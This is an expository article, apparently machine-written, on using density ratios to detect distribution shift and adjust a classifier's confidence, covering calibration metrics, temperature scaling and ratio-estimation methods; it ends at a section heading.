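# Density ratios for detecting distribution shift and adjusting a classifier's confidence

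## Why a classifier's confidence becomes unreliable when its inputs change

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of categories. It is usually a neural network that learns to assign these probabilities from labelled training examples. In use, it receives unlabelled inputs, which often differ from the training examples because they come from another camera, hospital or season. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift. Accuracy usually falls under distribution shift, but the probabilities the classifier gives its chosen categories tend to stay high, so people who rely on them get no warning. One family of remedies uses a quantity called the density ratio to estimate how well the training data cover each new input, and lowers the classifier's confidence where coverage is poor.

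The VisDA image set supplies a concrete case. Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017), in *VisDA*, took 1,907 three-dimensional computer models of objects in twelve categories (aeroplanes, knives, trucks and so on) and rendered them from twenty camera angles under four directions of light, which gave 152,397 artificial images. Against these they set 55,388 photographs of the same twelve kinds of object, cropped from a public collection. The renderings are a sample from the source, the distribution of the labelled training data. The photographs are a sample from the target, the distribution of the inputs the classifier meets in use, from which only unlabelled samples are available. (The photographs do have labels, but the rules of the exercise reserve them for scoring.)

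Peng and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, on renderings. It reached 99.92% accuracy on held-out renderings, but only 28.12% on photographs, averaged over the categories, and 2.9% on photographs of people. Its accuracy was this low even though they had started it from weights learned on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. When they trained it on photographs instead, it classified 87.26% of the held-out ones correctly, so the photographs were not too hard for the network.

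### What can change between source and target

Write x for the input, y for its label, and P_s and P_t for probabilities under source and target. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same:

P_s(x) ≠ P_t(x), but P_s(y | x) = P_t(y | x).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Rendered images might become more common relative to photographs, for example, but a picture of a truck still shows a truck in either case. In label shift, the mix of categories, P(y), changes while the inputs within each category look the same. A clinic sees more influenza in winter, for example, but each case has the same symptoms. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input can get a different label. This happens when a company rewrites its definition of spam to include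 messages it used to accept.

Real pairs of source and target datasets seldom show only one of these shifts. VisDA has about 2.75 renderings for every photograph, and without label shift that ratio would hold in each category. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift*, found that it ranges from 1.42 to 4.23 across categories. They still assume covariate shift in their mathematics. The assumption is hard to do without, because unlabelled target inputs alone can be used to detect a change in the inputs but not a change in the label that a given input should have.

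A classifier can fail on new inputs even when P(y | x) is unchanged, because training constrains its outputs only where there are source examples. Elsewhere it extrapolates, and its outputs may not match the true label probabilities. If it had learned those probabilities everywhere, its confidence would still be correct after the inputs changed.

### Where the confidence comes from

A classification network ends in one real number per category, the logits z_1, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

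p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

If a classifier assigns three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 doesn't change the prediction but raises the confidence to 0.87.

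This formula has no term that compares the input with the training data. The probabilities add up to one whether the input is a rendering, a photograph or static, and any input gets a high confidence if one logit is far enough above the others. With twelve categories, a logit that is 5 higher than each of the others gives a confidence of 93%.

### Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) calls this top-label calibration, to distinguish it from the stricter requirement that the probabilities of all the other categories also be correct.

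Checking it takes some grouping, since hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and computes the mean confidence and the accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, one point per bin. Points on the diagonal mean calibration, and points below it mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

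ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N the total. Take ten predictions and two bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.30, and both points lie below the diagonal.

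The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose three of the four low-confidence predictions had been right instead of one. That bin would then be underconfident by 0.35, and the ECE would be 0.38. Putting the same ten predictions in a single bin would give a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE would then be only 0.10, because the underconfidence in one group would partly cancel the overconfidence in the other. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists this dependence as a major limitation of ECE, along with its sensitivity to small test sets. Fifteen bins are common in practice.

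A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless, and better binning does not fix this. Suppose 70% of inputs belong to class A and 30% to class B, and a model ignores its input and always gives A a probability of 0.7. Its ECE is zero because it is right 70% of the time at 70% confidence, but it is useless because it treats every input alike. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about predictors that only output the base rate, and its measurements include a milder, real example. A classifier built on random, unlearned image filters got 74% of clean satellite and aerial images right, against 85% for classifiers built on networks pre-trained on such imagery, yet its ECE was nearly the same, at 0.039 against their average of 0.034.

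The Brier score separates them in principle. It sums the squared differences between predicted probabilities and outcomes over the categories, with 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the rest, then averages over predictions, so lower is better. The base-rate model scores 0.18 whenever A occurs and 0.98 whenever B does, 0.42 on average. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time has the same ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.095. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. However, it combines calibration with accuracy, so a change in the score does not show which of the two changed.

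### A correction with one constant

The standard way to correct a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. Scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted class doesn't change. Practitioners choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels in held-out source data.

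This method is simple but works well on inputs from the source. When Hekler and colleagues applied it to ConvNeXt, a convolutional image network from 2022, the network's ECE on ImageNet fell from 0.094 to 0.016.

The constant T carries over to the target only if the relation between logits and accuracy stays the same. For example, if a network is 97% confident and 90% accurate on renderings, a suitable T lowers its typical confidence to 90%. If its logits on photographs are just as large but its accuracy there is 50%, the same T still gives 90% confidence. Correcting this would require a much larger T, which can't be fitted without the missing labelled photographs.

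Lehmann and colleagues measured this effect on satellite and aerial images. They used sixteen image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features), of which fifteen were pre-trained and one was the set of random filters from the example above. They kept the encoders' weights fixed, trained a linear classifier on top of each, and tested on four sets of images overlaid with synthetic cloud in five grades. At the middle grade, mean accuracy had fallen from 0.84 to 0.34. The ECE had risen from 0.034 to 0.40 for encoders pre-trained on Earth imagery and from 0.038 to 0.24 for encoders pre-trained on everyday photographs. Almost all of the calibration error was overconfidence. Temperatures fitted on 400 clean images per dataset did not reduce it. With them, the average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the Earth-imagery encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the everyday-photograph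 encoders.

At the heaviest grade, cloud covers the entire scene, so a classifier can't fairly be expected to be accurate, but it can reasonably be expected to have low confidence. Yet the encoders' ECE at that grade was between 0.32 and 0.82. Discarding the least confident tenth of predictions, a common safeguard, improved accuracy less and less as the cloud thickened, until the gain was about zero. This means the ranking of inputs by confidence had also deteriorated, which a single temperature can do little to correct.

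These clouds are simulated and the encoders were never fine-tuned, so the exact figures should not travel far. Motion blur did much less damage than cloud in the same experiments, with a mean ECE of 0.17 and 0.07 for the two groups at the middle grade. But large errors also occur without simulated damage. *Expectation Consistency Loss*, a paper from 2026, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026)

 for short, reports an ECE above 55% for uncorrected ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-Sketch, where sketches take the place of photographs.

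According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration degrades under distribution shift even when a classifier keeps some of its accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift.

Distribution shift does not always worsen calibration. Hekler and colleagues compared three networks of the early 2020s, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three more traditional ones. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer networks were underconfident. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs gathered by the original protocol, their expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the traditional networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, which offset some of the newer networks' initial underconfidence.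 Fitting a temperature on the source data removes that underconfidence before the shift occurs. For EVA, at the two most severe grades of image corruption, temperature scaling left the ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than no correction at all. The newer networks' advantage also seems to depend on training, since calibration error again rose along with classification error once the networks had been fine-tuned on images of skin lesions.

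### A correction for each input

Roschewitz and colleagues tried choosing the constant T with shift in mind, on eight tasks with real shifts, including changes of scanner, hospital and country. To the source data used for fitting T, they added pictures of unrelated textures labelled as equally likely to belong to every category, which penalises high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. For single networks, this improved calibration under shift across the datasets. Calibration error on unshifted test data sometimes rose substantially, which is about what one would expect when the same T is used for both shifted and unshifted data.

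Even a single temperature fitted perfectly to the target data can leave a classifier overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Suppose half of the photographs resemble the renderings and the classifier gets 90% of them right, while it gets only 30% of the other half right, and its confidence is 0.9 throughout. A temperature that lowers every confidence to 0.6 makes the ECE zero, since overall accuracy is 60%. But like the base-rate model, the classifier is now underconfident by 0.3 on the first half and overconfident by 0.3 on the second. The mean squared difference between confidence and correctness would be 0.24, compared with 0.15 if confidence were 0.9 on the first half and 0.3 on the second.

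Wang and colleagues propose giving each input its own correction. They multiply the logits by the density ratio R(x), the source density divided by the target density at x, which is large where the source data cover the input well and small where they do not. They liken this factor to a "sample-wise temperature". With a factor of 1, the logits 2, 1 and 0 keep their confidence of 0.67. With a factor of 0.1, the three probabilities become 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which is nearly uniform. Estimating the factor requires target inputs but not their labels. The method assumes that the classifier is more accurate on inputs that the source data cover well, which can fail for a particular input. For example, a photograph may look like none of the renderings and still be easy to classify.

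## What a density ratio says about one test input

A probability density p(x) measures how much probability a distribution puts near x, per unit of length or, for inputs with many coordinates, per unit of volume. With p_s for the source density and p_t for the target density, the density ratio is

R(x) = p_s(x) / p_t(x).

If R(x) is 2, inputs like x are twice as common in the source as in the target, and if it is 0.1, they are a tenth as common. In an equal mixture of source and target inputs, R(x) is the odds that an input at x came from the source. The reciprocal, w(x) = 1/R(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x), is the importance weight. Multiplying the loss on each source example by w(x) makes the source sample stand in for the target sample.

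Papers use "density ratio" for both target over source and source over target. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, define it as target over source. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) does too, and treats "importance weights" as a synonym. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, use R in their own classifier and its inverse, w, in the reweighting method they compare it with. Wang and colleagues scale their logits by R but print the inverse in one of the formulas for computing it. Confusing the two reverses the correction, which raises the classifier's confidence on inputs where it should fall.

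### Two bell curves

Let the source be N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be N(1,1), the same curve moved one unit to the right. The constants in front of the two densities cancel, which leaves

R(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 1)²/2) = exp(0.5 − x).

| x | Source density | Target density | R(x) | w(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.00013 | 33 | 0.03 |
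| 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.054 | 0.08 | 12 |

The ratio equals 1 at x = 0.5, halfway between the two means, and falls by a factor of 2.72 for each unit increase in x. More generally, if the means are d apart, R(x) = exp(d²/2 − d·x). With d = 3, each unit increase in x divides the ratio by about 20, so even a modest gap between the means soon produces extreme values.

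### Why the source density alone is not enough

A simpler method, which needs no target sample, is to fit a model of the source density and distrust any input where that density is low. This works badly on images. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, recount the best-known failure, which Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019. A density model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to held-out CIFAR-10 photographs.

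Zhang and Wischik argue that it should not have seemed paradoxical for a density model to score shifted inputs above source inputs. Suppose the source is N(0,1) and the shifted inputs come from a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average log density under the source is −1.42 for source inputs and −0.92 for shifted ones, because the shifted inputs all sit near the peak of the source density. Even a perfect density model would therefore give the shifted inputs a higher average score. The ratio of source density to shifted density at x = 0 is 0.1, which correctly shows that inputs there are ten times as common in the shifted set.

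A density also depends on how one chooses to write the input down. A camera can record brightness on a linear scale or a logarithmic one, and the picture contains the same information either way. Suppose z = f(x) is such a change of coordinates, smooth and invertible. Where f spreads points apart, their density falls, and where f squeezes them together, it rises:

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

(With several coordinates, |f′(x)| becomes the absolute Jacobian determinant, which is the factor by which f changes small volumes.) In the example of the two bell curves, the new coordinate could be z = exp(−x). In the old coordinate, the source density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.054 at x = 2, so the second input looks seven times rarer. In the new coordinate, the source density is 0.40 at both inputs. The change of coordinates divides both the source and target densities by |f′(x)|, so this factor cancels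 in the ratio, and R is still 1.65 at the first input and 0.22 at the second.

Such a change of coordinates can alter the source density with practically no limit, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Replacing each x by the share of the source that lies below it makes the source density 1 everywhere, so the density no longer distinguishes one input from another. They also prove that for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates under which the density of each input equals its score. The inputs can thus be put in almost any order of "typicality" without losing any information about them. None of these changes affects w(x), the ratio of target to source density. In coordinates where the source density is 1 everywhere, for instance, the target density at each input is w(x).

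Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested this for searches in particle physics, using the same two bell curves in two dimensions. They trained two detectors on N(0,1) alone: a density model and an autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs and flags those it reconstructs badly. The third detector was a classifier trained to distinguish a reference sample from N(0,1) from a sample in which one input in ten came from N(1,1), and it scored inputs by a density ratio. All three worked in the original coordinates. After the flattening change, the first two detectors could no longer find the N(1,1) inputs, and after a change based on the hyperbolic tangent they systematically excluded them. The classifier did equally well in all three sets of coordinates.

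According to appliedAI TransferLab, reviewers for the ICLR conference rejected Le Lan and Dinh's paper mainly because they disagreed that anomaly detection should be invariant to changes of coordinates. The objection has some merit, since a good choice of coordinates already includes knowledge about what counts as unusual. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) makes this defence precise by proving that the source density ranks inputs in the best possible order if the unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly in the chosen coordinates. But a uniform spread in one set of coordinates is uneven in most others, so choosing coordinates amounts to guessing how the unfamiliar inputs are distributed. In effect, the source density is a density ratio with a uniform distribution in the denominator.

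Anyone searching for unknown anomalies has to guess that denominator. Smola, Song and Teo (2009), in *Relative Novelty Detection*, let the user supply it as a second sample. For a classifier trained on renderings and then used on photographs, the unlabelled photographs are that sample.

The cancellation requires f to be invertible, and the features inside a neural network usually are not. For example, f(x) = |x| merges −3 and 3. The ratio is 33 at −3 and 0.08 at 3, but the ratio computed from |x| = 3 is 0.16. In general, the ratio after a lossy map is the average of R over all target inputs that the map merges, and here nearly all of them are at 3. An unusual input can therefore get a ratio close to that of more common inputs that share its features.

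### Is it closeness to the training data?

Wang and colleagues describe the density ratio as reflecting the "closeness" of a target input to the source. This is a fair description in outlier detection, a common setting where most test inputs resemble the training data and a few do not. In this setting, which *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) covers, ordinary inputs have ratios close to 1 and outliers have ratios close to 0. If, for example, 95% of the target is drawn from the source distribution, then p_t(x) is at least 0.95·p_s(x) everywhere, so R(x) can never exceed about 1.05. R(x) falls where the other 5% are concentrated.

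The description does not hold without that overlap. In the example of the two bell curves, the inputs −3 and 3 have the same source density, but their ratios are 33 and 0.08. Only about 13 of 10,000 source examples would lie at or below −3, which gives a classifier little to learn from. The ratio is large there only because target inputs are even rarer. At x = −10, where neither sample would realistically contain anything, it is above 36,000. A classifier that multiplies its logits by R would be extremely confident at such inputs despite having almost no data there.

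The opposite error occurs with Zhang and Wischik's narrow target. The source density peaks at x = 0, and about 800 of 10,000 source examples lie within 0.1 of that point. Yet R is 0.1 there and rises to 8.6 at x = 0.3, farther from the centre of the source. A classifier could therefore be thoroughly trained around 0 and still have its confidence cut there, only because target inputs are concentrated in that region.

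Since the target density is the denominator, R also changes with the target sample. The input x = 2 has a ratio of 0.22 when the target is N(1,1), but 12 when the target is N(−1,1). If half of the target inputs come from N(1,1) and half from the source distribution, the ratio is 0.36. The input, the source data and the probability of each label are the same in all three cases. Adding a few thousand near-identical video frames to the target sample would lower the ratio for every image that resembles them, but the classifier's accuracy on those images would not change.

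The ratio also depends on the mix of categories. Suppose the renderings were indistinguishable from the photographs within each category, and no two categories looked alike. If trucks made up 20% of the renderings but 10% of the photographs, the ratio would be 2 for every truck. If knives made up 5% of the renderings and 10% of the photographs, it would be 0.5 for every knife, even though the photographs of knives looked just like the renderings.

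Where the source has no mass, R is 0. For example, if the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target is uniform between 0 and 2, R is 2 up to x = 1 and 0 beyond it. R is therefore 0 both at 1.01, just past the edge of the training data, and at 1.99, far outside it. A ratio of 0 is still usable, whereas the importance weight w is infinite at those inputs. Liu and Ziebart say one advantage of their classifier is that, unlike reweighting, it does not require the source to cover the target. Where R is 0, their classifier gives every category the same probability.

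For images, the zeros could be a serious problem. People can usually tell a rendering from a photograph, so the exact ratio on raw pixels may be close to 0 for every photograph, easy or hard. Le Lan and Dinh advise some scepticism about such clean separations, because even slight Gaussian noise makes both densities positive everywhere. But a positive density can still be negligibly small. Wang and colleagues show two photographs of trains, and the cluttered one has a lower estimated ratio and a less certain prediction. If both exact ratios are near 0, a difference like this probably depends a lot on the features and the estimator, but it could still be useful.

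If a source and a target have identical inputs but opposite labels, their densities are the same, so R is 1 everywhere. With two categories, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on the source is then wrong 99% of the time on the target. A ratio other than 1 doesn't show whether the labels changed either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports the same limitation for monitoring the explanations of a model's predictions, which stay the same when only the labels change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs.

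### What the ratio must average to

Although R can take almost any value at a single input, its average over the target has a fixed upper limit. To average over target inputs, one multiplies by p_t(x) and integrates, and p_t(x) cancels:

E_t[R(x)] = ∫ p_t(x) · p_s(x)/p_t(x) dx = ∫ p_s(x) dx ≤ 1,

where both integrals run over the inputs with p_t(x) > 0. The last integral is the share of the source that lies where the target has some density. It equals 1 if the target covers the source, and is smaller otherwise. With a source uniform between 0 and 1 and a target uniform between 0 and 0.5, R is 0.5 at every target input, and so is the average. The mirror image also holds: w averages to at most 1 over source inputs, and to exactly 1 if the source covers the target.

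This identity limits how common very large ratios can be. If the average ratio over target inputs is at most 1, no more than a share 1/k of them can have a ratio of k or more, so at most about 3% can have a ratio of 33 or more. In the example of the two bell curves, only about 3 in 100,000 do. The problem at x = −3 is therefore rare, as long as the inputs come from the target distribution that the ratio describes. The identity doesn't limit how common small ratios are in the same way. In the same example, 69% of target inputs have a ratio below 1, and the average reaches 1 only because a minority have much larger ratios.

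The identity also provides a quick check on any set of estimated ratios, and some estimation methods enforce it. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) describes one such method, KLIEP, which requires the estimated ratio to average to 1 over the distribution in its denominator. The check can also show which distribution is in the denominator of an undocumented ratio. For example, over target inputs from N(1,1), R averages 1 and w averages 2.72.

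The test becomes less reliable as the shift grows. For two bell curves with a gap of d, the variance of R over target inputs is exp(d²) − 1. With d = 1, the standard deviation is 1.3, so the average over 1,000 target inputs should be within about 0.08 of 1 most of the time, and an average of 0.5 would point to a bad estimate. With d = 3, the standard deviation is 90. Half of all target inputs then have a ratio below 0.011, and the average depends on a few very large ratios that a sample of 1,000 will usually miss. An average far below 1 could then mean that the target leaves out part of the source, that the estimate is bad, or that the sample is too small.

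## How density ratios are estimated from samples

The ratios in the examples so far came from densities with known formulas. No formula is known for the density of renderings or photographs, so the ratio has to be estimated from two samples alone, n_s inputs from the source and n_t unlabelled inputs from the target.

### Dividing two estimated densities

The obvious approach is to estimate both densities and divide one by the other. Kernel density estimation, for instance, places a small bump on every example and averages the bumps, so the estimate is high where many examples lie close together. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) note in *KMM-CP* that this approach performs poorly in moderate or high dimensions.

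Estimating densities with bumps fails when inputs have many coordinates because examples then have almost no close neighbours. If the inputs fill a cube of side 1 evenly and each bump covers a smaller cube of side 0.2, the small cube contains about 2,000 of 10,000 examples with one coordinate, about 3 with five, and nearly always none with ten. Wider bumps don't help much. With 100 coordinates, the small cube needs a side of 0.955 to contain 1% of the examples, which blurs almost everything. Dividing one estimated density by the other then magnifies the errors. If the estimated target density is a hundredth of its true value, R is a hundred times too large, and if no target example is close enough to count, R is infinite.

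Estimating both densities is also more work than the ratio requires. Liu, Takeda and colleagues (2017), in *Trimmed Density Ratio Estimation*, consider densities proportional to exp(θ·f(x)), where f(x) is a list of features and θ a list of coefficients. If the source has coefficients θ_s and the target has θ_t, the ratio of their densities is proportional to exp((θ_s − θ_t)·f(x)), so it depends only on the difference between the coefficients. Any structure the source and target share cancels out, however complicated.

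### Fitting the ratio directly

*Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2007) presents kernel mean matching, which weights each source example so that the weighted source sample resembles the target sample. For example, if inputs are either 0 or 1 and average 0.5 in the source and 0.75 in the target, weights of 0.5 on the zeros and 1.5 on the ones raise the source average to 0.75. These are the exact importance weights w(x).

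For richer inputs, the method matches the averages of many features at once. With x_i for source examples, z_j for target examples and φ for the features, it minimises

‖ (1/n_s) Σ_i w_i φ(x_i) − (1/n_t) Σ_j φ(z_j) ‖²,

subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and an average weight within ε of 1. Expanding the square leaves only products φ(x)·φ(x′), which a kernel function k(x, x′) supplies directly, so a quadratic solver can find the weights without ever computing φ. The user chooses the kernel, B and ε. The result is a list of weights for the source examples, not a function. Swapping the two samples gives estimates of R at the target inputs instead, but an input that arrives later has no ratio until someone solves the problem again.

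KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, does produce a function. Its log-linear version models R as

r(x) = exp(δ·f(x)) / N(δ),

where N(δ) is the average of exp(δ·f(z_j)) over the target sample. Dividing by N(δ) makes the estimated ratios average 1 over that sample. KLIEP then chooses the coefficients δ that maximise the average of log r(x_i) over the source sample. This brings the product p_t(x)·r(x) as close as possible to the source density in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two densities p and q is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over inputs from p.

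For the two bell curves N(0,1) and N(1,1), the single feature f(x) = x is enough to express the ratio. With unlimited data, the source average of δx is 0 and the log of the normaliser N(δ) is δ + δ²/2, so KLIEP maximises −δ − δ²/2. The maximum is at δ = −1, which gives r(x) = exp(0.5 − x), the correct ratio. Any local maximum of the objective is also a global maximum, but the user has to supply features that can express the ratio.

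Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) minimises the average squared error ½E_t[(r(x) − R(x))²]. This looks impossible without knowing R, but R·p_t = p_s, so E_t[r(x)·R(x)] equals E_s[r(x)]. Multiplying out the square and dropping the term that doesn't contain r leaves

½E_t[r(x)²] − E_s[r(x)],

and both averages can come from samples. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, writes r(x) as a weighted sum of fixed functions φ_l(x), usually kernels centred on some of the examples, and adds a penalty (λ/2)·Σθ_l² on their weights θ_l. The solution takes one matrix inversion, θ = (H + λI)⁻¹h, where H is the target average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ and h is the source average of φ(x). Since nothing forces r(x) to be positive, users set negative values to 0.

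The penalty shrinks the estimated ratio most where target inputs are rare. If each function φ_l marks a separate bin, the estimate for a bin is its source share divided by the sum of its target share and λ. With λ = 0.01, a bin with 40% of the source inputs and 20% of the target inputs gets 1.90 instead of 2. A bin with 0.2% and 0.1% gets 0.18 instead of 2, which would lower the classifier's confidence only because data there are scarce.

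### The domain classifier

A domain classifier turns the problem into ordinary classification. One labels every source example s and every target example t, pools them, and trains a binary classifier to predict the label. Near an input x, the pool contains source and target examples in proportion to n_s·p_s(x) and n_t·p_t(x). Bayes' rule therefore gives

P(s|x) = n_s p_s(x) / [n_s p_s(x) + n_t p_t(x)],

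P(t|x) = n_t p_t(x) / [n_s p_s(x) + n_t p_t(x)].

The denominators cancel in the quotient P(s|x)/P(t|x), which leaves (n_s/n_t)·R(x). Solving for the ratio gives

R(x) = [P(s|x)/P(t|x)] × [n_t/n_s].

If a domain classifier trained on 10,000 source images and 1,000 target images gives an image P(s|x) = 0.9, the odds that the image is from the source are 9. The source sample is ten times as large, so the density ratio is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the image is slightly more typical of the target despite its high P(s|x). Omitting this correction would multiply every ratio by ten. If the ratio scales the classifier's logits, and those logits are 2, 1 and 0 for this image, its confidence would be 0.9999 instead of 0.64. The estimated ratios would also average about 10 over the target instead of at most 1.

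The counts in the formula must be the numbers of examples from each sample used to train the domain classifier. If each training batch contains equal numbers from both samples, or if the training loss is the sum of each sample's average loss, the factor n_t/n_s becomes 1.

Any probabilistic classifier, including a deep network, can be used to estimate the ratio, but its probabilities must be accurate near 0 and 1. With equal numbers of samples from the two distributions, P(s|x) = 0.99 gives a ratio of 99 and P(s|x) = 0.999 gives 999, so an error of 0.009 changes the ratio tenfold. The same error at P(s|x) = 0.5 changes it by less than 4%. Errors near 0 can matter more for confidence. If P(s|x) drops from 0.091 to 0.0099, R falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and a classifier whose logits of 20, 10 and 0 are multiplied by R goes from 67% confidence to 37%.

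The domain classifier therefore also needs to be calibrated. This is easier than calibrating the category classifier, because temperature scaling here requires only the origin of each held-out example, which is known, and not its category. A single temperature may still leave errors in the tails, where there are few examples with which to detect them.

### One family of losses

These methods share a common form. Choose a strictly convex function f and measure how far f lies, at the true ratio R, above the tangent line drawn at the estimate r:

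f(R) − f(r) − f′(r)·(R − r).

The gap is never negative and is zero only if r = R. Its average over the target is a Bregman divergence. Replacing E_t[f′(r)·R] by E_s[f′(r)], as in the least-squares derivation, turns it into

E_t[f′(r)·r − f(r)] − E_s[f′(r)] + constant.

*Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (Nagumo and Fujisawa, 2025) lists the choices of f used by the standard methods and groups kernel mean matching with least squares.

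| Method | f(t) | Loss to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_t[r] − E_s[log r] |
| Least squares | (t − 1)²/2 | ½E_t[r²] − E_s[r] |
| Domain classifier | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | E_t[log(1 + r)] + E_s[log(1 + 1/r)] |

The choice of f determines how heavily errors are penalised at different values of R. If an estimate is half the true ratio, least squares penalises the error 10,000 times as much at R = 10 as at R = 0.1. The factor is 100 for KLIEP and about 15 for the domain classifier. An estimator of R that is penalised mainly for errors at large values is a poor fit for a method that lowers confidence where R is small. Fitting w by least squares and inverting the result shifts the emphasis to small R, because w is large there. The domain classifier gives the same estimate whether it is used to fit R or w, if its loss weights the two samples equally.

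### Overfitting to the two samples

A neural network can make some of these losses arbitrarily low without learning the ratio. If it can distinguish individual training examples, it can output 0 at every target example and a large number c at every source example. The least-squares loss is then −c, so training keeps raising c. Kato and Teshima, in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020), call this train-loss hacking and suggest that it caused the serious overfitting they saw with neural least-squares fitting. The KL loss has no lower bound either, as *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) points out.

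Their remedy requires a known ceiling on the ratio. If R(x) never exceeds 1/c, then p_t(x) − c·p_s(x) is never negative, so E_t[r²] − c·E_s[r²] cannot be negative for the true distributions. When it becomes negative on the training sample, the network is overfitting. For least squares, one can therefore minimise

½·max(0, E_t[r²] − c·E_s[r²]) + E_s[½c·r² − r],

which equals the original loss as long as the bracket is positive and can never fall below −1/(2c). The bell curves have no such ceiling, so the user would have to choose c by judgement.

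The domain classifier's loss cannot fall below 0, but its logits still grow without limit once it separates the training examples perfectly. This is a problem when the inputs that need a ratio are also its training examples. A network that has memorised a photograph as "target" gives it a ratio near 0, whether or not the renderings cover it well. Cross-fitting avoids this problem. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) uses a version of cross-fitting that splits each sample into several parts, leaves out one part at a time, trains a domain classifier on the rest, and applies it only to the part left out.

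### When the samples are too easy to tell apart

Even without memorising its training data, a domain classifier can estimate ratios badly when source and target barely overlap. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. Almost any reasonable boundary classifies nearly every example correctly, so the loss is close to zero whether the estimated ratios are good or bad. A source example with an estimated log ratio of 10 adds 0.00005 to the loss, and one with an estimate of 20 adds practically nothing. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 22,000, but the difference in loss is so small that training barely favours either.

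In their experiments, the problem appeared once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Two bell curves of variance 1 reach this value when their means are 6.3 apart. Images reach it through many small differences. If 160 independent coordinates each shift by half a standard deviation, the divergence is also 20 nats, although no single coordinate looks unusual.

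More data reduces the estimation error surprisingly little. Rhodes and colleagues estimated the density ratio between two normal distributions with standard deviations of one millionth and 1. The problem had only one unknown parameter, which ruled out the model and the optimiser as causes of error. The estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, and the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

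### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

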